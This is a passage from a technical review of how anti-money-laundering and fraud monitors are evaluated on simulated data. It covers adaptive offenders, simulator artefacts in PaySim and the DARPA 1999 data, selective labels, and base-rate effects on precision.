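| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Multi-GIN | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Multi-GIN+EU | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Multi-PNA | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Multi-PNA+EU | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Multi-GAT | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The SAML-D column fits the suspicion about scripts. The tree models, which classify one transaction at a time, do badly there, while the graph networks are almost perfect. The launderers must therefore be detectable mainly by who pays whom, and the inserted typologies are the most likely reason. In AMLSim, XGBoost reaches 0.92 without using the network, so individual laundering payments must differ from ordinary ones in some way that has little to do with typologies.

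All five graph networks have their lowest F1 on TransXion, though Multi-GAT scores only slightly lower there than on AMLworld. Their AUC remains high, between 0.95 and 0.97, because they still rank most laundering above most legitimate payments. They do worse at the top of the ranking, which is the part a bank's staff would review. TransXion has 4,641 laundering transactions among about 3 million, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would produce about 30,000 false alerts.

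The results for the tree models are less convincing. LightGBM's AUC is 0.41 on TransXion, which is worse than guessing, and 0.49 on AMLSim. XGBoost, a similar method, reaches 0.79 and 0.99 on the same data. LightGBM was most likely set up incorrectly, so its results deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues also write that both tree models do worst on TransXion, but XGBoost's F1 is lower on SAML-D.

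Comparing whole datasets can't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the datasets also differ in size, honest behaviour and how common laundering is. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled experiment that kept AMLworld's population and changed only the laundering. The table gives average precision first and F1 second.

| Version of AMLworld | Multi-GIN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
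| Unedited | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Edited without a monitor's guidance | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| Edited with a monitor's guidance | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.38 |

Unguided edits made the laundering easier for XGBoost to find, so arbitrary changes do not reliably help an offender. Guided edits lowered every score, though XGBoost's F1 fell by only 0.02. This is the paper's best evidence that feedback from a monitor has an effect of its own.

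The published dataset is fixed, however. Its launderers adapted once, to the monitor that guided the edits, and they do not react to any monitor a later researcher tests on them. That researcher is therefore testing against scripted adversaries, although the edits have improved their scripts.

### Tax schemes and audits that evolve together

Hemberg and colleagues let both sides adapt. Their program, STEALTH, keeps a population of 100 tax schemes and another of 100 audit score sheets. A scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. A score sheet assigns a weight to each type of event that an auditor could notice. Because auditors have limited resources, the weights must add up to one, so raising one weight means lowering others.

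If event i has weight aᵢ and occurs fᵢ times in a scheme, the scheme's audit score is s = Σ aᵢfᵢ, which the researchers interpret as the likelihood of an audit. If d is the loss the scheme lets the taxpayer deduct, the scheme's fitness is d(1 − s) and the score sheet's is −d(1 − s). The program tests each scheme against half the score sheets, and each score sheet against half the schemes. It keeps the fitter schemes and score sheets, recombines them, makes random changes and repeats the process. The researchers ran this 100 times, for 100 generations each, in three versions.

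In the first version, no event on the score sheets could reveal iBOB, a known scheme that uses partnerships to make the taxable gain on a sale disappear. The program found iBOB in 34% of the runs, and in those runs the scheme took over the population. It is as if the two-route example had a third route that nobody could inspect.

In the second version, the score sheets covered iBOB and every other profitable trick available. The audits won from the start and kept winning.

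In the third version, the researchers set the lowest weight on each score sheet to zero, so that every auditor ignored something. The two populations then kept changing in response to each other without settling. Schemes came to exploit whatever most auditors were ignoring, the score sheets slowly gave it more weight, and a scheme that exploited a different gap then spread. New schemes spread quickly while audits took longer to catch up, which Hemberg and colleagues think is also true of real audits. In the two-route example, an inspector who always moved to the route that offenders had just used would be in the same cycle, and could end it by choosing at random.

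The researchers designed the third version to produce the cycles, so the cycles are not evidence about real taxpayers. STEALTH also uses a very simplified tax law, and its schemes had not yet been checked against tax-return data. In practice, it could help find schemes before promoters do. When the researchers added more layers of partnerships, the program found a variant of iBOB that worked in the new structure. But it can only combine the kinds of transaction and asset that the researchers listed for it, so it cannot find a scheme that relies on anything else.

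### Market manipulators trained against a detector

TransXion's reward and STEALTH's fitness function leave out much of what an offender loses by adapting. Wang and Wellman measured part of that loss in *Market Manipulation* (2020). They studied spoofing, in which a trader places large orders without intending them to go through, in order to mislead others about supply or demand and move the price. Their simulated market includes traders who learn from the visible orders and can therefore be misled.

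The experiment began with a scripted spoofer and a detector that could distinguish its orders from those of a market maker, a legitimate trader who offers both to buy and to sell. A neural network then learned to alter the spoofer's orders. Its training minimised

L = L_adv + λL_reg,

where L_adv is high when the detector recognises the altered orders, and L_reg is the average squared difference between the altered orders and the originals. The second term was meant to preserve the manipulation, and λ, which sets its weight, was 1. Next, the researchers trained a new detector on the original and altered orders together. They went through this cycle three times, and each time they put the altered orders back into the simulated market to see what they achieved.

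| Trader | Payoff | Effect on price, relative to the original | Caught by the previous detector | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 1.00 | | 100% |
| First adaptation | 362 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 310 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 303 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trading plan without spoofing | 324 | 0 | | |

The detection rate is nearly useless here because it is about 0% or exactly 100%, depending on which side moved last. The effect on the price is more informative, and it falls every time. By the second adaptation, the spoofer earns no more than a trader who follows the same plan without spoofing (the difference between 310 and 324 is not statistically significant). A monitor that catches nobody may still be effective if offenders can avoid it only by giving up most of what they wanted.

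Wang and Wellman caution that a cleverer adaptation might evade detection while keeping more of the manipulation's effect. Their network learned to keep its orders close to the originals rather than to make money, so a spoofer trained directly on its payoff might find a better strategy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) drops the original script and investigates whether a learning algorithm can discover manipulation by itself in a market that allows it, and whether it does better than a conventional mathematical strategy.

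### Difficulty and realism

Anyone can make a benchmark harder by deleting a useful column or mislabelling some of the offences, so low scores are not evidence of realism. Chen and colleagues nonetheless present TransXion's low scores as demonstrating "increased difficulty and realism". Their separate evidence of realism concerns the payment network as a whole. On an average day, for example, 89% of TransXion's active accounts belong to a single connected network, against 38% in AMLworld and less than 0.1% in SAML-D, and studies of real payment systems also find one large connected network. This supports the realism of the simulated population, but it is not evidence that the edited schemes resemble real laundering.

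TransXion is difficult partly because the detectors lacked information that a bank would have. Many of the simulated offences are suspicious only because they don't fit the customer's profile. But Chen and colleagues left profiles out when they compared TransXion with older datasets, because most of those datasets have none. When they added the profiles, XGBoost's AUC on TransXion rose by 0.085, and average precision rose for all four graph networks they tried, including from 0.29 to 0.32 for Multi-GIN.

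TransXion has a budget for edits and rejects impossible ones, but its reward has no term for the fees, delays or risk of involving more people that the edits would create for the launderer. Some of its schemes may be hard to detect but too slow or expensive for anyone to use. A simulator can address this by including a penalty for adapting in the offenders' reward. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models launderers who watch which accounts the authorities freeze and adjust their behaviour, with a penalty that rises the further they move from their preferred strategy. Field data can help to set such penalties. Yang found more switching among products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, as one would expect if switching methods has a fixed cost that only larger gains can cover.

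Östman and colleagues based the difficulty of their simulation on the rate of false alerts at real banks. They searched automatically for laundering settings that would make 98% of a simple detector's alerts false. This target stops designers from making the task as hard as they like, but it does not determine how the launderers behave, because many kinds of laundering could produce that rate.

### Offenders trained against one monitor

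An offender that adapts to one monitor may learn only that monitor's weaknesses. Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer, provides clear evidence of this. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise such programs, keeping those that did best. When each program evolved against a single opponent, the resulting programs together could defeat or draw with 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them defeated only about 28%.

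If the offenders in a benchmark are specialised against one monitor, comparing it with other monitors is unfair. The monitor that guided their training will look weak, and a different one may look strong only because nobody has searched for its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested whether edits carry over between kinds of monitor by using a tree-based monitor to guide the edits and a graph network, Multi-GIN, as the detector. Multi-GIN's average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.43, a larger drop than in their main experiment, so the edits did carry over, at least for this pair.

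Training against many opponents is a more general remedy. In the full version of the Core War experiment, each new program had to beat all its predecessors, and later programs did better against human-written opponents that were not used in training. Wang and Wellman similarly trained each of their detectors on every earlier version of the spoofer. However, Kumar and colleagues found that programs from separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. A test population of only such generalists could lack variety, so it would be worth keeping some specialists as well, each trained against a different monitor.

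The most direct solution is to train new offenders against each monitor under test. This takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on how well the training went. If the search for a weakness was poor, the monitor will seem robust. Tong and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation because a learning algorithm only approximates the attacker's best replies.

### What real offenders know

The agent in TransXion gets a score after every edit and can try again as often as the training allows. A real launderer may learn only that a bank has closed an account, and each failure can cost money or lead to arrest. Östman and colleagues argue that criminals could do little with a simulator, because banks' detection systems are opaque and outsiders don't know their risk thresholds or labelling practices. They were defending publishing AMLgentex, but the argument is plausible, and it implies that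 fully informed adversaries are unrealistic.

In Tong and colleagues' model, whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, so an attacker who knows less cannot leave the defender worse off. The result against a fully informed attacker is therefore a lower limit on how well the defender does, and a bank can use it without knowing how much real offenders know. Offenders can also learn without making many attempts themselves. Promoters sell the same tax shelter to many clients, and Kassa and Costa describe how corruption helps traffickers at Rotterdam to adapt. Even limited feedback can be useful. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), simulated fraudsters played by language models saw only what their banned accomplices had done in public, and the monitor's average recall still fell from roughly 90% to about 75%.

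However, a lower limit is not always the right basis for choosing a policy. In the two-route example, if a share k of offenders adapt and the rest follow the script, always inspecting A catches 0.8(1 − k) of all offenders, while inspecting at random catches half. The two policies are equal when k is 0.375, and no policy in between beats the better of the two, so always inspecting A is the right choice as long as fewer than 37.5% of offenders adapt.

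Field evidence on how many offenders adapt is mixed. The importers Yang studied may have offset the reform's entire effect by switching methods, but *Popping the balloon effect*, a review of research on drug enforcement, concludes that such displacement is less extensive than people often claim. The share who adapt probably varies with the offence and with how much they stand to gain by switching. A bank with no estimate for its own customers would be safer planning on the guarantee, because always inspecting A could mean it catches nobody.

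## Simulator errors that reveal the offenders

Whether simulated offenders follow a script or adapt, a monitor may be able to find them without learning anything about crime. It can do so through a simulator artefact, a regularity created by the simulation's code that separates offenders from others and would not exist in reality. Suppose the programmers rounded honest payments to whole dollars but forgot to round the launderers'. A monitor that looked for cents would catch every launderer in the simulation and be useless in a bank. (AI agents add a further problem, since the monitored agent may itself recognise the simulation.)

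### PaySim's balance columns

PaySim has a well-documented artefact. Each row gives the sender's balance before and after the transaction, so anyone can check whether the figures add up. For an outgoing payment, let b₀ be the old balance, b₁ the new balance and a the amount. The discrepancy is

d = b₀ − b₁ − a.

For the sample row described earlier, d = 1,089.00 − 28.69 − 1,060.31 = 0. In a real ledger, d would be close to zero for nearly every payment. But in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (July 2026), Rahil Sharma found a discrepancy of less than one currency unit for 99.45% of PaySim's frauds and only 21.3% of its legitimate transactions. An XGBoost monitor with access to the sender's balances reached an average precision of 0.998.

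*Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst, 2023) had already described the same leak in another form. A monitor does exceptionally well on PaySim if it calls a transaction fraudulent whenever the amount equals the sender's old balance. PaySim's fraudsters usually empty the account, which leaves a new balance of zero and no discrepancy between the amount and the change in balance. Many other rows show a balance of zero both before and after a payment, however large the payment was. Visbeek and colleagues interpret these as accounts at other banks, with zeros filled in for the unknown balances. The leak therefore probably arises because the recorded balances match the transaction amounts in the frauds but not in much of the honest activity.

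The discrepancy is not enough by itself. A monitor that flagged every row in the public sample whose discrepancy was below one unit would catch about 8,168 of the 8,213 frauds, but it would also flag about 1.35 million legitimate transactions, so its precision would be 0.6%. To reach 0.998, XGBoost must have combined the balances with other clues, such as the type of transaction, since all of PaySim's frauds are transfers or cash withdrawals.

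Deleting the column that contained d was not enough, because the monitor could recalculate d from the sender's two balances and the amount. A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, but a series of comparisons can pick out rows where the old balance and the amount are both around 200,000 and the new balance is zero. Hundreds of trees together can do this for any amount. Sharma therefore removed both balance columns and kept the amount. Average precision fell to 0.768, and the monitor's recall on PaySim's own frauds was 89%.

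The 0.768 figure is not a reliable measure of the monitor's true performance. Someone who takes over a real account may well empty it, and a bank would want its monitor to notice. Removing the sender's balances removed that clue along with the artefact. On the other hand, Sharma kept the recipient's balances, because their link to fraud was not as close to perfect. PaySim's developers are stricter. In their description of the dataset, reproduced on the data site Baselight, they warn that detected frauds are cancelled and that nobody should use any of the four balance columns for fraud detection.

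Users suspected the developers of generating the frauds with a rule that the amount equals the sender's old balance. Visbeek and colleagues report that the developers denied this and again said that the bank behind the original data had probably cancelled the transactions it recognised as fraud, which set the sender's old balance to zero. This explanation does not fit the sender's columns. A cancelled payment should leave the sender's balance unchanged, which would make the discrepancy as large as the payment, and an old balance of zero would not equal the amount. Cancellation explains the recipient's columns better, since money that never arrives leaves the recipient's balance unchanged.

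Visbeek and colleagues repaired the data instead of deleting the columns. Where both of a sender's balances were zero, they set the old balance equal to the amount. Many legitimate transactions then also appeared to empty the sender's account, so the simple rule no longer singled out the frauds. They made a similar change to the recipients' balances and added columns marking which accounts originally had only zero balances. After these changes, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.82.

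The paper's own method, which searches for a short formula, had an F1 of 0.78. According to the paper's derivation, the best formula flags a transfer if both of the recipient's balances were originally zero and the amount is close to the largest in the recipient's recent transactions. A fraud expert at an international bank found this plausible, because stolen money is harder to recover once it has gone to another bank. That reason is sensible, but cancelled transfers to empty accounts would leave the same zeros, so the formula may depend on a second artefact, which the added columns preserved. An expert's approval can't rule this out, because people can often think of a criminal motive for something the code produced by accident.

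### Separate amounts and inserted links

Artefacts can arise whenever a program generates crime and ordinary activity by different rules. AMLgentex draws the amounts of laundering payments and normal payments from separate bell curves, so users can make detection easier by moving the curves apart or harder by moving them together.

The amount of a single payment is weak evidence of laundering. Östman and colleagues plotted the amounts at one simulated bank and found only slight differences between normal and laundering payments. But some laundering schemes contain more than 40 payments, and averaging them makes the difference clearer. In the published settings, the mean is 637 kronor for normal payments and 799 for laundering payments. The average of 20 independent payments would have a standard deviation of about 67 kronor (300/√20) for normal payments and about 36 (163/√20) for laundering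 payments. A monitor that pooled the payments in a scheme could therefore distinguish the two fairly well, as long as account balances did not limit the amounts much. However, an automatic search chose the 799 figure, so learning it would teach the monitor nothing about launderers.

The way a program inserts schemes into the network can also give them away. AMLgentex starts with a blueprint of which accounts can pay each other and adds connections only for laundering, so any payment between accounts that the blueprint does not connect is laundering. A monitor has no access to the blueprint, but it may detect side effects, such as launderers having more counterparties than they otherwise would. Real honest people sometimes pay strangers too, but in this simulation they can pay only the accounts that the blueprint connects them to.

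Sharma may have created an artefact of this kind while trying to avoid the old one. To test whether network information helps, Sharma added 40 fraud rings to PaySim, each with five accounts and six transfers, and kept their balances consistent. The ordinary monitor caught 30 of the 39 ring transactions in the test data, and a monitor with network features caught all 39.

The network features included how many times each account appears. Each ring has five accounts and six transfers, and each transfer involves two accounts, so a ring's accounts appear 2.4 times each on average. Visbeek and colleagues report that only 0.15% of PaySim's sending accounts take part in more than one transaction. A monitor could therefore catch most of the rings by flagging any sender that appears twice, which would be absurd in a real payment service. The perfect score is thus weak evidence that network features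 would help against real rings.

### Simulated network attacks in 1998 and 1999

Computer security researchers faced the same problem more than two decades ago. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare systems that detect network intrusions. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and ran attacks against it. The data became a standard benchmark.

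McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that its background traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. Real internet traffic contains a lot of "crud", odd packets that are harmless but can look like attacks, and the laboratory gave no sign of having included any. The simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations, but its traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh checked, compared with about 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations.

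The attacks were also unrealistic as a group. The laboratory used roughly similar numbers of each of four kinds, although probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, were by far the most common in practice. Apart from probes, the attacks hit only a handful of machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other machines. McHugh argued that the experimenters had to show that the artificial environment had not affected the results, and that they had not done so. McHugh did not show that any of these defects had changed the results, or accuse any participant of ignoring machines to reduce false alarms.

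Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the suspicion by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. During testing, it raises an alarm at any value it has not seen before, unless it has reacted to one in the past minute.

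They ran it on the simulated traffic, then again after mixing in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server. There were 177 attacks to find.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
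| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |

The best version found 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic. The top four systems in the official evaluation had each found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

Source addresses revealed attacks so well because the simulated internet was tiny. In two weeks of attack-free traffic, only 29 outside addresses connected to the base, and half of them had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a new address was a good sign of an attack. New addresses are routine on a public web server. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses over ten weeks, and new ones kept arriving.

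"Time to live" is a counter that each router reduces by one, so that lost packets eventually expire. In many attacks it was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this was because the laboratory generated the attacks and the background traffic on different computers. They considered most of the attacks correctly simulated, many of them with published attack code. As in PaySim, the main fault was in the simulated honest activity.

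More sophisticated detectors had also benefited from such errors. Mahoney and Chan tested five, including four they had developed, and judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack works. They allowed SPADE 200 false alarms and the others 100 each.

| System | Simulated traffic: attacks found | Of which plausible | Mixed traffic: attacks found | Of which plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
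| SPADE, in a mode that uses source addresses | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

The share of detections that were plausible rose for every system, though Mahoney and Chan call their criteria somewhat subjective. But the number of plausible detections fell, by more than half for NETAD, so the loss of artefacts can't fully explain the lower scores. Real traffic is more varied, so it also causes more false alarms and makes signs of an attack harder to pick out.

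### Finding and removing artefacts

The one-byte detector is a good model for a first test of any simulated dataset, in which the researcher trains a very simple monitor on one column at a time. If any of these monitors does well, the researcher works out why and considers whether the reason would exist outside the simulation. Mahoney and Chan used an early part of the data to select the bytes that found at least one attack for every ten false alarms, then tested those bytes on later weeks.

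This test can miss an artefact that reveals offenders only in combination with something else. For example, a researcher who screened PaySim's columns by precision would have dismissed the discrepancy, which scores only 0.6%. Screening by AUC would have flagged it, since the figures for frauds and legitimate transactions imply an AUC of about 0.89. Using more than one measure therefore helps, as does testing pairs of columns and simple network counts. A high score also does not prove that a column contains an artefact, because some real offences have one obvious sign.

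Researchers who find an artefact can remove the suspect column, along with any others from which a monitor could reconstruct it, and retrain the monitor. The remaining columns may still be a problem. In one PaySim fraud that Sharma examined in detail, the recipient's opening balance of zero was one of the two strongest reasons for the monitor's score, though PaySim's developers had warned against using that column. Removing columns can also discard real evidence, as it probably did with emptied accounts. Correcting the simulator and generating new data would avoid this, but people who have only the published dataset can't do that.

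Östman and colleagues try to prevent artefacts while choosing the settings for a simulation. Their search trains a decision tree on each candidate dataset and measures the importance of each column, meaning how much it contributes to the tree's decisions. If ψᵢ is the importance of column i, ψ̄ is the average importance and N is the number of columns, the search tries to minimise

f₂ = |ψ₁ − ψ̄| + |ψ₂ − ψ̄| + … + |ψ_N − ψ̄|.

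With four columns, f₂ is zero if each has an importance of 0.25, and 1.44 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The search also tries to match the target for false alerts described in the previous section. It looks for settings that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other, and the researchers then choose the one closest to the false-alert target. They can therefore still choose a dataset in which one column matters far more than the others.

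An artefact can also pass this test by affecting many columns at once. AMLgentex calculates an account's average, median, smallest and largest payment separately for each of four periods, which makes 16 columns. If launderers' payments have unusual amounts, the importance may be spread over all 16 and look even. The decision tree's inputs include the number of counterparties an account has but not their identities, so it would miss most artefacts in the shape of the network. There is also no reason to expect real clues to be equally important, so the search may weaken a realistic clue.

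TransXion has safeguards at the point where it inserts a laundering scheme. Chen and colleagues accept a scheme only if it meets these conditions:

- Each participant takes the place of exactly one existing account, and every sender still pays the same recipients.
- The account's usual activity fits the participant's role.
- The scheme fits into a feasible period, with its payments in the original order.

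If a scheme fails any of these checks, the program rejects the whole scheme. This should prevent crude errors, such as a student's account suddenly handling a company's payments. XGBoost's average precision on TransXion was only 0.17, which is also some evidence that individual payments contain no obvious artefact.

But the conditions cover only the errors that the designers thought of. For example, none of them requires the participants to have dealt with one another before, so a scheme can still connect strangers. After inserting the schemes, Chen and colleagues check that the network as a whole still has realistic statistics, but laundering makes up only 0.15% of the transactions, so an artefact in every laundering payment could leave those statistics almost unchanged. Rejection may also bias the sample towards schemes that are easy to fit into the network.

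Mobile and card payments are much more common in TransXion than transfers and cash, and Chen and colleagues warn that a monitor might also learn to rely on the payment format instead of the behaviour. They recommend comparing monitors separately for each format. A more general test would insert some honest patterns using the same code that inserts the laundering. If a monitor flagged those too, it would probably be reacting to the insertion.

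The remaining method is to mix in real activity, as Mahoney and Chan did. They changed the times on real traffic so that it seemed to arrive during the simulation, and checked which properties of the traffic each detector used. If a detector could use one of these properties to tell real traffic from simulated, they altered the detector or the data. They also kept the simulated background traffic. Without it, all the ordinary traffic would be real and all the attacks simulated, so any trace of the simulation would identify an attacker. Even in their mixture, such a trace would still be a weak clue, because all the attacks were simulated but only about half of the ordinary traffic was.

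They also worked out when mixing will succeed. Let r_S be the number of different values that a property has in the simulated traffic, r_R the number in the real traffic and r_M the number in the mixture. Then

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

The simulated traffic contained 29 distinct outside addresses (r_S) and the real traffic contained 24,924 (r_R), so the mixture had at least 24,924 and the artefact disappeared. For the receiving machines' addresses, r_S was 16 and r_R was 1, because all the real traffic came from one server. The mixture could have at most 17, so any artefact there would remain. All five of LERAD's remaining implausible detections in the mixed data depended on the receiving machine's address.

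Real activity also contains real offenders. Mahoney and Chan searched their university traffic by hand and found 33 suspicious web requests, but could not be sure they had found them all. If a bank mixed simulated launderers into its own records, its undetected launderers would count as honest customers, and a monitor that caught one would lose points for a false alert. The bank would also have to run the test itself and keep the data private, so outsiders could not repeat it.

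## Measuring a monitor when offences are rare and labels incomplete

A bank can't fully assess its monitor because it doesn't know about the launderers it has missed. A full assessment needs four counts: the offences the monitor flagged (true positives, TP), the offences it missed (false negatives, FN), the innocent cases it flagged (false positives, FP) and the innocent cases it left alone (true negatives, TN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), and recall is TP / (TP + FN). A bank's staff review the alerts, so they can estimate TP and FP. Hardly anyone reviews the remaining cases, so the bank doesn't know FN and can't calculate recall. A simulator supplies all four counts.

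### Selective labels

A label is called selective when it exists only because of an earlier decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and cites work from 1983 on a medical version called verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the patients with a firm diagnosis are not representative, and a new test judged on them alone may have its accuracy misestimated. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as evaluating with data from the same decision system that people want to improve. In a bank, that system is the old monitor and the staff who review its alerts.

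Results based on such labels are easy to misread. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* uses a real bank's data to test a model that suppresses alerts likely to be false. The model cut false positives by 80% and kept over 90% of the true positives. The 90% is a share of the alerts that deserved attention, not of all laundering. If the bank's rules caught one launderer in ten, the rules and the model together would catch about nine in a hundred.

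### Training on labels that no bank has

Researchers use a simulator's ground truth both to score monitors and to train them, but it is only good for scoring. Training on it gives a monitor information that no real monitor has, including examples of laundering that nobody would have detected and correct labels for every case as soon as it happens. The resulting score shows how well a method could do with perfect labels, and a bank that trained the same method on its own records should expect worse results.

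*KONTOGRAPH* (August 2026) deals with incomplete labels by training monitors on the simulated bank's labels, which mark a crime as confirmed only after both the rules and an investigator have caught it. The records show any crime the rules missed as legitimate, and a monitor receives only the verdicts that investigators would have reached by the time it is trained.

The simulation produced 1,562,860 payments over 270 days, of which 2,995 were criminal. The simulated bank confirmed 14.5% of these, or about 434, as criminal. It confirmed payments from evasive versions of the schemes about half as often as payments from the standard versions.

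That difference can make a bank choose the wrong monitor. Suppose the bank has confirmed 20 of the 100 laundering payments from standard schemes and 10 of the 100 from evasive schemes. Monitor A catches all the standard payments and none of the evasive ones, while monitor B does the opposite. Each has a true recall of 50%. But on the 30 confirmed payments, A's recall is 67% and B's is 33%. The bank would choose A, although B catches 90 of the laundering payments that the bank has missed so far and A catches 80.

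*KONTOGRAPH*'s own results have this weakness. Of the 303,129 payments in the test data, 44 had a confirmed criminal label, and the best monitor caught 40 of these, a recall of 91%. But if crime was spread evenly over the simulated period, the test data contained about 580 criminal payments. The monitor's true recall could then be anywhere from 7% to 99%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed ones it caught. The simulator's ground truth would settle this, but *KONTOGRAPH* scores its monitors only on confirmed labels, and warns that its ranking of them reflects the bias in those labels. Training the monitors on the bank's labels and scoring them against the ground truth would have been more informative.

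### What missing labels cost

Östman and colleagues tested how much missing labels reduce monitors' performance, using the published AMLgentex dataset, in which 1,850 of 100,000 accounts launder money. They pooled the data of all 12 institutions, gave each monitor labels for only a share of the accounts, and varied that share. The monitors were logistic regression, a simple neural network, and three graph neural networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). As in their experiment with changing typologies, they scored the monitors by average precision at recall above 60%, because they considered it especially important not to miss launderers. They averaged the results over ten runs.

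All the monitors did worse with fewer labels. GCN and GraphSAGE did best overall, but their performance fell the most as labels were removed, while the others changed modestly. A comparison with complete labels would therefore exaggerate the advantage of these two methods for a bank with few confirmed cases. Even with 60% of the labels, average precision was only about 0.15, roughly eight times what random flagging would achieve, since 1.85% of the accounts launder money.

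The experiment probably understates the problem. The monitors were trained and tested on the same network over the same 16 weeks, so they were not tested on new behaviour. The researchers also set the share of labels directly, whereas in a bank the missing labels belong disproportionately to the launderers who are hardest to detect. Finally, the monitors in this experiment could ignore unlabelled accounts. In *KONTOGRAPH*, an undetected launderer is mislabelled, so the monitor learns that the launderer's behaviour is normal.

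AMLgentex can simulate wrong labels too. The user can have it mislabel accounts at random, mislabel those in a particular typology, or mark innocent accounts as suspicious because they dealt with a launderer. The last error imitates guilt by association, which Östman and colleagues think also affects real monitoring. The experiment varied only the share of labels, so we can't tell from it which kind of error does the most damage.

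### The effect of the base rate

Even with perfect labels, a monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are offences. Let b be the base rate, r the monitor's recall and f the share of innocent cases it flags. Then its precision is

P = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The table applies this formula to a monitor that catches 90% of offences and flags 1% of innocent transactions. The base rates come from Altman and colleagues, who compared AMLworld with AMLSim and an early simulated dataset called MLDP.

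| Data | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MLDP | 3 in 5 | 99% |
| AMLSim | 1 in 762 | 11% |
| AMLworld, more crime | 1 in 807 | 10% |
| AMLworld, less crime | 1 in 1,750 | 5% |
| Two patterns found at an Italian bank | about 1 in 21,000 | 0.4% |

The monitor distinguishes offences from innocent transactions equally well in every row. In 1.75 million transactions at AMLworld's lower rate, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 offences, but also about 17,490 innocent transactions. The Italian figure leaves out any other laundering at the bank, so the true base rate there was probably higher.

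The base rate also depends on whether one counts accounts or transactions. In AMLgentex, 1.85% of accounts but only 0.28% of transactions are involved in laundering. A monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 63% if it judged accounts and 20% if it judged transactions, so comparing precision between the two makes little sense.

Measures that include precision have the same problem. Altman and colleagues ran LightGBM, with added information about the payment network, on their two largest datasets. Its F1 was 0.49 on the dataset with more crime and 0.17 on the other. If precision and recall were both 0.49 on the first dataset, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.37. The rest of the drop must have other causes. Altman and colleagues point out that laundering patterns last longer in the low-crime data. The monitor also had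 fewer examples to learn from.

When offences are this rare, a monitor may have to flag cases that it scores as very unlikely to be criminal. In *KONTOGRAPH*, the threshold that minimised costs was a score of about 0.0004. Converting the monitor to another file format pushed some payments over that threshold and increased the number of alerts from 6,458 to 7,232. A test that compared only average scores would have missed the increase, because the average changed by less than one ten-millionth.

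### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags, FP / (FP + TN). Banks usually use the term for a share of alerts instead. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which is based on 63 interviews, defines the industry's version as the share of alerts that investigators consider neither unusual nor suspicious. If the investigators are right, this is FP / (FP + TP), or one minus precision.

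The two false positive rates can differ greatly. On AMLworld's low-crime data, the monitor in the table has a rate of 1% in the statistical sense and 95% in the industry's sense. When Östman and colleagues cite rates of 90–98% for real banks, they mean the share of alerts that are false, and they tuned their simulator to match it. If 98% were the share of innocent customers flagged, a bank would have to investigate almost everyone.

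The monitor in the table does far better than chance, but 95% of its alerts are false because laundering is rare. If 5% of a bank's customers were launderers, a monitor that flagged customers at random would have the same share of false alerts. An evaluator therefore can't judge a monitor by its share of false alerts without knowing the base rate.

The industry's figure also includes the investigators' mistakes, since a launderer they wrongly dismiss counts as a false positive. Redhead's interviewees mostly put the share of false alerts at 80–90%, and the share that leads to a report to the authorities at 2–10%. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4%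 of the reports. Neither the reporting rate nor the follow-up rate measures how many alerts concerned actual laundering, since investigators can report innocent people and the police can have reasons not to follow up a good report.

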